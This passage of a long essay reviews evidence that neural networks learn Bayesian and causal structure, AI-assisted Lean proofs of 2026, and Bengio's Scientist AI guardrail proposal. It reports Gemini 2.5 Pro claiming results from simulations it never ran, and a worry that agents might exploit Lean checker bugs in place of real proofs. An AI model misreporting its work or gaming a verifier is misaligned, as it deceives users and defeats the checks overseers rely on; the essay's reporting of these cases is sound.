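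Finally, the theorem is about a network's predictions and doesn't specify how the network computes them. An enormous table of the frequencies in the training data would also satisfy the theorem. Researchers therefore have to test networks on new cases and look inside them.

### Small networks on problems with exact answers

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTMs, a kind of network that reads one input at a time and carries a memory forward, on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayesian answer. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting flips of a coin with unknown bias. In the other four, an agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training on episodes of 20 steps, the networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents.

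To compare the internal workings, the researchers trained another network to translate between the LSTM's memory and the quantities an ideal agent would track, such as the numbers of heads and tails for a coin. Translating from the LSTM to the ideal agent worked well, but translating the other way did not always work, probably because the LSTM's memory held more information than the task required. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave an LSTM in different states. On the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks matched the ideal agent's states fairly well, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. A match between states is therefore weak evidence that a network works like the ideal agent, unless their outputs also match.

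Agarwal and colleagues made memorisation practically impossible. In one of their tasks, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different one. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes. The network sees a code's pairs one at a time. After 17 pairs, three answers remain, and each should get a probability of 1/3. On 2,000 new codes, the entropy of a small transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits.

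A harder task used hidden Markov models, in which a system moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol that depends on its state. An observer has to weigh each new symbol and allow for the system having moved. Each sequence had its own probabilities, which the network received at the start. On sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, a transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits. At 50 symbols it was 0.029 bits, which is much worse but still small. This suggests that the network had learned a procedure it could keep applying beyond the training length.

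Agarwal and colleagues also compared designs, using a transformer that did less well on the hidden-state task. Mamba is a newer design whose memory updates depend on the input. The plain network has neither attention nor memory. In the recall task, a network must give the partner of a symbol that appeared earlier.

| Network | Secret code: error in bits | Hidden states: error in bits | Recall: accuracy |
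|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain network | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

The same training objective favored Bayesian behavior in all four designs, but two of them failed badly on at least one task. Training for accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a network will acquire Bayes-structure, even though accuracy on a task may require it. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), offers an explanation for why attention succeeds. Gradient descent makes a transformer draw more heavily on whichever earlier symbols reduce the loss more than average, then adjusts the information stored at those symbols to suit the predictions that use it. The general version of this explanation still rests on conjectures.

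### Belief states inside a transformer

A network could make Bayesian predictions without representing beliefs in any form researchers can recognise. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in transformers trained to predict the output of hidden Markov models.

One of their illustrations is a process that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle is starts by giving each position a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the observer should give a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second symbol is also 1, it must have been the random bit, and the next symbol is certain to be 0.

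Different beliefs can imply the same prediction for the next symbol. Before seeing anything, the observer gives 0 and 1 equal chances. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer again gives them equal chances, but now knows that the random bit is next and that a 0 will follow it. A network that stored only its next prediction could not distinguish these two beliefs.

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers calculated this fractal from the process, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer to the correct beliefs. The map's outputs formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it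 on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the outputs collapsed to a point, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

Another experiment used a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. Many of the process's 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's internal states closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) but not distances between the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). In this case the beliefs were spread over several layers and could not be recovered from the last layer alone.

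These are the clearest examples of Bayes-structure that nobody built in, but they come from tiny artificial worlds. Also, recovering a belief with a linear map does not prove that the network uses that belief to make its predictions.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Given the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

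In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed that the model infers a hidden concept. Documents in its training data tend to stick to one kind of content, such as short biographies, so a good predictor has to work out which kind it is reading. The examples in a prompt also provide evidence about the concept, but they read slightly oddly together, because a real biography would move on to Einstein's career instead of to Gandhi.

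Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still infers the right concept if the evidence in each example outweighs any misleading evidence from the odd joins between examples. Suppose each example is eight times as likely under the right concept as under its rival, and each join favours the rival by at most two to one. Each example and its join together then favour the right concept by at least four to one, so five examples favour it by at least 4⁵, or 1,024, to one.

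They tested the idea on artificial text generated from five hidden concepts. With 64 examples of ten symbols each and a vocabulary of 50, a 12-layer transformer answered 81% of the test questions correctly and a 16-layer one 85%, even though both predicted the training text equally well. When the training text had only one concept, the transformers did not learn from examples. They also failed on prompts that used concepts absent from training, as expected under Bayes' rule for hypotheses with a prior probability of zero.

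LSTMs did better than transformers in this experiment, reaching 96%, but Agarwal and colleagues later found that LSTMs failed on hidden Markov models. Xie and colleagues used the same five concepts throughout, so a network could store them in its weights, while Agarwal and colleagues used new probabilities for every sequence. Because the tasks differ in this way, it is too early to say which designs can learn Bayesian inference in general.

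One result fits the theory poorly. When Xie and colleagues rearranged the same four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. If the examples are independent, their order carries no information, and a Bayesian who knew this would ignore the order.

### The martingale test and a reply

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this kind of problem into a formal test. A Bayesian's average prediction should not change because the Bayesian imagines extra data, a condition known as the martingale property. With three heads in four flips, the probability of heads is 2/3. Suppose the predictor now makes up a fifth flip using that probability. If it is heads, the prediction rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. The average is

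2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3,

exactly as before. A predictor that overreacted to heads, and went to 0.8 and 0.5 instead, would average 0.7. It would have become more confident of heads without learning anything.

Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian by having language models up to GPT-4 continue lists of random results. Most models passed when given 50 coin flips and asked for 25 more, although GPT-4 often did not. Failures were more common with continuations of 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical example written in words. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the Bayesian hypothesis.

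They had falsified the exact version of it. They recognised that no language model could satisfy the property perfectly, and that small errors build up. If a model goes wrong on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. So they concentrated on short continuations, but some models failed even on those. They also suggested that instruction training might explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on coins.

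In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accepted these findings but asked how much the errors increased log loss. They proved that the average log loss from using one arbitrary order equals the log loss of the prediction averaged over all orders, plus an extra loss from not averaging. When they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 256 earlier symbols, the models' log loss was 0.011 to 0.020 bits higher than that of Bayesian predictions for random symbols with two possible values, and 0.022 to 0.039 bits higher for those with four.

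These small numbers are less impressive than they look. Suppose the right answer is 2/3, and a model answers 60% when the examples come in one order and 73% when they come in another. Its predictions are on average only about 0.015 bits worse than the right answer, so the gap can be small even when order effects are large enough to matter to someone making a decision. After 256 flips, a program that just reported the share of heads would usually be within about 0.0001 bits of the Bayesian answer, far closer than Qwen2.5. Chlon and colleagues' better evidence comes from short lists, where counting gives unseen symbols a probability of zero, and the models' predictions were clearly closer to Bayes' rule than to counting.

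The two papers disagree more about what "Bayesian" means than about the results. Language models of that period were approximately Bayesian on simple problems, with systematic errors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reasonably argues that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly follows it, and that the system's departures from the model may be especially informative.

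### Models that write out the calculation

Results differ when a model can reason in writing before it answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with invented worlds containing eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. An AI system made up all the names, so a model could not rely on facts from its training data. The researchers gave each model the starting probabilities and the rules linking proteins to results. The model then chose experiments and updated its probabilities.

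Without written reasoning, every model tested updated badly, and by the end gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer, and Google's Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian throughout. The recent models' remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors.

In a harder version, no formula gives the exact answer, so a solver has to estimate it by simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it made crude approximations or reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run Python, it wrote a suitable simulation and matched the ideal.

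Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers broke the basic rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These results make it hard to argue that the models' answers come from a single stable set of beliefs.

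This evidence differs in kind from the fractal in the transformer. A student who works through Bayes' rule on paper has shown that they know the rule, but their quick judgements may not follow it. Filbry and colleagues found that the quick judgements mostly do not follow the rule.

### Teaching a model to update

Training can improve the quick judgements. Linlu Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to recommend flights to a user whose preferences were unknown. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred. One version learned from the user's true choices, and another from the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which were sometimes wrong because the program did not know the user's preferences either.

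Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined both versions of Gemma 2 9B in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version trained on the Bayesian program's guesses chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the true choices. The original model's rate of agreement was close to the one in three expected by chance. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the program, it usually leaned towards the program's second choice, as a slightly imperfect Bayesian would.

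With unlimited data, training on the true choices should also have produced Bayesian predictions, because those minimise log loss. The gap between the two versions therefore shows how far practical training can fall short of them. A true choice early in the conversation is a noisy training signal because it depends partly on preferences the model has no evidence about yet, whereas the program's guess depends only on the evidence so far.

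Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the user's preferences, the models' internal beliefs, from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one. Inserting a particular belief shifted the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations to some extent, and moving its beliefs into the other model made that model more Bayesian, though not as good as the Bayesian-trained one. No single layer or position in the text carried the whole effect, and more accurate decoded beliefs did not reliably accompany more Bayesian recommendations. These beliefs do seem to affect the model's recommendations, but the researchers could identify the basis for only part of its behaviour.

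### Why a robust agent needs causal information

Minimizing log loss on purely observational data does not particularly favor learning the direction of causation, because the direction matters only when somebody intervenes.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which copes well with enough interventions must have learned causal information. The idea of the proof is to recover causal facts from the points at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly saying whether a pavement is wet, without seeing it. An experimenter makes it rain with probability r and otherwise dries the pavement, and tells the agent the value of r. The probability that the pavement is wet is

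r × P(wet | do(rain)).

The best answer is "wet" once this exceeds 1/2. If the agent switches to "wet" at r = 0.625, then P(wet | do(rain)) must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. Suppose another agent believes that wet pavements cause rain, and that pavements are wet 30% of the time. It would expect that making it rain has no effect on the pavement. Since r × 0.3 never reaches 1/2, it would never answer "wet" and would lose points.

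Repeating this with other interventions and mixtures of them lets Richens and Everitt reconstruct the whole causal network behind whatever the agent is trying to achieve. If the agent is only close to optimal, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the agent's shortfall. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any such intervention.

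The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor only makes a diagnosis. Richens and Everitt expect that further work can remove this condition.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent does well under interventions on every relevant variable and mixtures of them, and it knows which intervention has taken place.
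- The environment is not one of the rare cases in which finely balanced numbers hide a cause from the agent's decisions.

Nobody has shown that a language model meets the third condition. As with log loss, the conclusion is about information. It implies that someone could work out the causal network from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent contains anything like a graph.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the world. Here a world model is a set of probabilities for what happens next after each action in each situation. The agent must be able to pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem then guarantees that someone can recover each probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

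√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. To extract the model, a researcher gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot might choose between opening a stiff door at most k times in 100 attempts and opening it more than k times. If the robot changes its preference when k is about 70, it must be acting as if the door opens about 70% of the time.

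This theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can see the whole current state and reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the competence the theorem requires.

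They present the result as an answer to Rodney Brooks's case against world models, and for long-term goals it is a strong one. But they also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes need not reveal any world model through its choices, even if it performs its task perfectly. Brooks's insect-like robots were closer to that kind of agent, so the theorem does not show that he built them badly.

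The theorems are also relevant to Yudkowsky's ambiguous remark to Hanson about causal graphs. They prove that some idealised agents must learn causal information in some form, but they do not prove that designers must supply the graphs.

### Language models and causal statements

Language models differ from a network trained only on weather observations because their training data include reports of experiments and direct statements about causes. A model can learn to write that smoking causes cancer the same way it learns the capital of France. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether language models' good scores on causal benchmarks reflect real causal reasoning. In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that such models were "causal parrots" that repeat causal facts people have already written down.

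Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested this by removing the familiar facts. They told seventeen language models which of several lettered variables were correlated, and under what conditions, then asked whether a causal claim followed. The models did little better than chance. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the problems. In another test from 2023, which supplied the causal graph and the numbers, GPT-4 answered about 62% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and about 70% when instructed to work through the formal steps.

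New names for the variables should not have affected a model that had learned the rules of causal inference. These results are good evidence that the models of 2023 relied heavily on familiar wording, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which reason at length before they answer. Those newer models can probably apply Pearl's rules to a graph they are given. Filbry and colleagues' experiment with invented proteins showed that written reasoning helps greatly with unfamiliar names, but it tested probability rather than causation. It is less clear whether today's models rely on a consistent causal model when nobody asks for one.

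There is some evidence that networks can learn structure that supports interventions. Richens and Everitt cite work on a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model. When they altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position, even for positions that could not occur in its training data. The predictions therefore depended on the representation. However, a game with fixed rules is much simpler than the world people write about.

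### What this means for the two readings

These experiments support the constraint reading and help answer the objection that it is empty. Shai and colleagues derived the fractal from the theory before they found it in the network, which is very different from choosing a prior to fit a method that already works. The martingale tests also show that a system can fail to meet the constraint.

The evidence still doesn't show that every accurate mind has Bayesian structure, because nearly all of these networks were trained on a score that only Bayesian predictions can optimise, or on a reward that a Bayesian agent would maximise. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes agents trained to be cautious about risk and about situations they know little about, unlike the usual ideal Bayesian agent. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, whose thesis was about reaching true beliefs rather than choosing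 actions, but it shows that the structure depends on what the training rewards.

The design reading gets much less support. In the small networks, Bayesian updating and recognisable beliefs appeared without anyone writing probabilities into the system, which is the outcome least expected under the design reading. Explicit probability was useful in two cases: training on the Bayesian program's answers worked better than training on the true answers, and Gemini needed a simulation to solve the hardest protein problems. Both were small problems with clearly stated rules, where someone had already chosen the variables.

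Designers who wanted explicit models so that they could inspect them may get some of that benefit by extracting a causal model from a trained agent, as Richens and Everitt suggest. They did this in simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, where the extracted model became more accurate as the agent's decisions improved. Doing the same for a language model would require testing its decisions under a vast number of interventions, and it would work only if the language model already handled most of them well.

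## Where logic and explicit probability are used beside neural networks

Developers can connect a neural network to programs that apply logic and probability exactly, instead of relying on what the network learned in training. In *The Nature of Logic*, published in November 2008, Yudkowsky held that logic is better suited to checking proofs than to finding them. Two days later, in *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, he pitied people who proposed hybrids of logic and neural networks. Mathematics is a good place to test both remarks, because networks and proof checkers together produced some of the most important results of 2026.

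### How a network and a proof checker work together

Most of these systems use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of Lean's logic, a form of type theory that is more expressive than first-order logic. A proof can also cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library that holds nearly 300,000 theorems according to the mathematician Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

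Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean keeps a list of assumptions (a and b are even) and a goal (a + b is even). A network might propose these steps:

| Proposed step | Lean's response |
|---|---|
| Write a as m + m and b as n + n | Accepted, because a and b are even |
| Show that a + b is twice m × n | Rejected |
| Show that a + b is twice m + n | Accepted, and no goals remain |

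The second step isn't true in general. If a is 2 and b is 4, then m is 1 and n is 2, and 2 × 1 × 2 is 4 instead of 6.

A typical system repeats this on a large scale:

1. A person or a language model translates the problem into a Lean statement.
2. The network reads the current goal and proposes several next steps, each with a probability.
3. Lean tries each step. It returns an error message if the step fails and the remaining goals if it works.
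4. A search program continues from the most promising positions until one of them has no goals left.
5. The kernel checks the finished proof.
6. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that it proposes the steps of successful proofs more often.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked roughly like this in 2024, using a method adapted from the one that had mastered Go. It trained on tens of millions of Lean statements, trying to prove or disprove each one. It then solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, though some took up to three days. In many newer systems, a language model writes long stretches of a proof at once and revises them using Lean's error messages. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes one such tool, AxiomProver, which has produced complete machine-checked proofs for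 open research problems in roughly 24 hours.

The network is needed because Lean's rules determine which steps are valid but not which are useful. If every position allows 30 plausible steps and a proof takes ten, there are 30¹⁰, or about 600 trillion, sequences to try. A network that narrows the choice to three steps at each position reduces that to 59,049.

The checker is needed because correct attempts at a hard problem are rare. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is right, and a grader accepts every right proof but also 1% of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted proof is right is then

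0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01.

A network trained on the accepted proofs would learn almost entirely from wrong proofs. If the grader let through only one wrong proof in a billion, more than 99.99% of the accepted proofs would be right.

### The proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof, with a version in Lean, that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in a post of the same title, AI agents reached the solution after about 88 hours, having sent each other 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

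(Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent almost a year on the problem with a lot of help from AI, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's model had learned from their sessions. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.)

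In October OpenAI released 722 papers with results on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns against treating all of these as verified. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 42% with a complete Lean certificate and noted that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems.

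OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, because 55% of the papers have none, and three picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time.

A Lean proof can also be valid but prove the wrong thing, and so can a proof about Yudkowsky's computer chip. Xena gives an example in two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false as written. An expert would notice this at once. But a recent Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

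In November Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had made the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Two programs had confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib that experts had vetted long before.

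The variety of checkers was a response to bugs in Lean itself, which AI models had become very good at finding. Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* a worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the required proof, although he had not seen one try this without being told to. In response, he supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker and a proof that the checker is consistent. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof still assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and that bugs in the software that runs the checker could still cause errors.

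Hardly anyone understands the Riemann proof yet. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) reports that Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two days after the release, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein published a 265-page guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but that draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Because logic allows detachment, mathematicians can still cite the result without following how Claude reached it.

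### What happened to the two remarks

These results largely confirm that logic is better suited to verification. Networks and the people guiding them supplied the ideas, and Lean checked the steps. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that an engineer proving a chip correct still had to suggest which intermediate results to prove next. Networks now do much of that work, as well as much of the tedious work of writing proofs in a form a computer can check. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic produced a formal version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

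The remark needs a qualification, because programs built on logic had occasionally made discoveries without any neural network. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, after about eight days of computing. Such successes were rare, and they came in areas where a few simple rules generate every possible step.

Yudkowsky's dismissal of hybrids has held up less well. AlphaProof and AxiomProver each combine a neural network with a logical system, and neither part could do the other's job as well. This is much closer to what Minsky recommended in 1990. The theorem provers exploit the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so they are not compromises for the sake of balance. Yudkowsky's own account of logic pointed to this division of labour two days before he mocked the idea of a hybrid.

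### Whether this vindicates neurosymbolic AI

Researchers call systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs "neurosymbolic". The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued for such systems for decades, often against prominent supporters of neural networks. In 2025 he said that language models that write and run code vindicated his view. He and others also count theorem provers and the protein-folding program AlphaFold as neurosymbolic.

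The argument is strongest for long, exact procedures. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves (2¹⁰ − 1). A model that writes out each move correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting them all right. The same model can write a program of a few lines that solves the puzzle for any number of disks, and a computer will run it without mistakes. Similarly, Gemini succeeded on the hardest protein problems once it could run Python.

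Scientific American reports that many researchers think the case against symbolic methods is overstated. They cite Stockfish, the best chess program, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. The article describes symbolic systems as clear and good at reasoning but poor with messy concepts such as those in human language.

Critics of this view reply that the network does the general work and uses logic as a tool, and that this no more makes the combination a new kind of mind than a calculator does for an accountant. A language model can use Lean for a proof, Python for a simulation and neither for a letter. Lean would have proved none of the major results of 2026 without a network or a person to propose steps. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* also reports that the company's model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad as a general-purpose reasoning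 model, scoring 35 points out of 42. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, with no proof checker.

This reply is convincing about where the ideas come from, but it understates what the tools contribute. Nobody could have trusted 250,000 pages of argument about the Riemann hypothesis without a mechanical check. Developers also use exact checkers to train networks, whereas the accountant did not learn arithmetic from millions of corrections by the calculator. Some of a network's skill may therefore come from a symbolic program, even when the network later works alone.

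Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "neurosymbolic". If it covers any network that calls a program, nearly every commercial chatbot qualifies, and the label is little help in designing one. One reader of Marcus's newsletter went further and described AI as a digital computer, itself a symbolic system, emulating a neural system that in turn emulates a symbolic one. Marcus has also made a stronger claim, that networks need built-in machinery for manipulating variables and rules. The success of general language models with external tools doesn't support that claim. Researchers can measure how much the tools help by removing them and seeing how much worse a system does on each kind of task.

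### Bengio's proposal for a Scientist AI

Some researchers want to build explicit probability into AI to make it safer. The best-known proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" in February 2025, and that June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. The system would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. It would propose explanations for what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities.

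One part of the system would generate theories T that might explain the data D. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, D) = Σ P(answer | question, T) × P(T | D).

By Bayes' rule, P(T | D) is proportional to P(T) × P(D | T), where the prior P(T) favours simpler theories.

Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to learn to generate good ones. Bengio's group had introduced a suitable method, the generative flow network or GFlowNet, in 2021. It builds an object piece by piece, and gradient descent trains it to produce each object with a probability proportional to a score. If the score is P(T) × P(D | T), the network should produce a theory that scores 0.03 three times as often as one that scores 0.01. Standard reinforcement learning, which maximizes the score, would tend to produce only the higher-scoring theory.

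In 2022 members of the group used a GFlowNet to generate Bayesian networks, adding one arrow at a time. Five variables allow 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to calculate the exact probabilities, and the GFlowNet's results were close to them. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. This is a direct example of using a neural network to reason about explicit causal models, but a theory of a company or a disease would be far larger, and its variables would not be given in advance.

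Ordinary training already makes language models roughly Bayesian on simple problems, but what they learn to predict is text. A Scientist AI would treat a written claim as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate whether it is true. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a product is safe, and that its manufacturer would call it safe 99% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it were not. After reading the manufacturer's claim, the probability that the product is safe should be

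(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.81.

The claim is almost no evidence that the product is safe, because the manufacturer's wish to sell it explains the claim nearly as well as its safety would.

Bengio also wants to use such a system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the risk was too high. In this invented example, three theories fit the data:

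| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm if true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The total risk is about 1.2%, and most of it comes from a theory that is probably false. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, whereas one that used only the most probable theory would calculate a risk of 0.1% and allow it.

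### Objections to the proposal

The same example shows why approximation is a serious problem. If the system samples 100 theories according to their probabilities, it has a 37% chance of missing theory C. It would then put the risk at about 0.3% and allow the action. More samples would make this error less likely, but nobody can tell from the samples alone whether the network has failed to learn about some important theory.

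In 2024 Bengio and colleagues published a more cautious approach that bounds the risk under the true theory. If the true theory is on the list, there is at most a 1% chance that its probability ever falls below a hundredth of its starting value. A guardrail can therefore use the worst risk estimate among the theories that have not fallen that far. But if theory C started at 5%, it has fallen only to a fifth of that, so the guardrail would have to treat the risk as 90%. A system this cautious might block almost everything useful. The guarantee fails if the true theory was never on the list, so the old problem of where hypotheses come from remains.

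Somebody must also specify what counts as harm, and an exact probability of a badly defined event offers little protection. A predictor without goals may still become part of an agent when a company uses it. The company could ask how likely each of a thousand plans is to make money, then carry out the best one. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents directly, too. A guardrail fits that situation better than a complete replacement for agents, provided that companies are willing to accept the delays and blocked actions.

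Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that his work at LawZero had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution to AI's greatest risks, but his optimism is not a test of Scientist AI. A convincing test would compare its warnings with those of an ordinary language model of similar cost, in new situations where the correct probability of harm is known.

Scientist AI comes closer to the design reading than any of today's leading systems. Its designers would choose Bayes' rule as the target and keep theories and probabilities explicit. But they would not write the theories or choose the variables, and a network trained by gradient descent would do most of the inference. They would understand what the system was meant to calculate much better than how it did so. Readable theories would still let people examine the reasons for an answer, as long as those theories produced it. Researchers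 could check this by changing a theory and seeing whether the answer changed accordingly.
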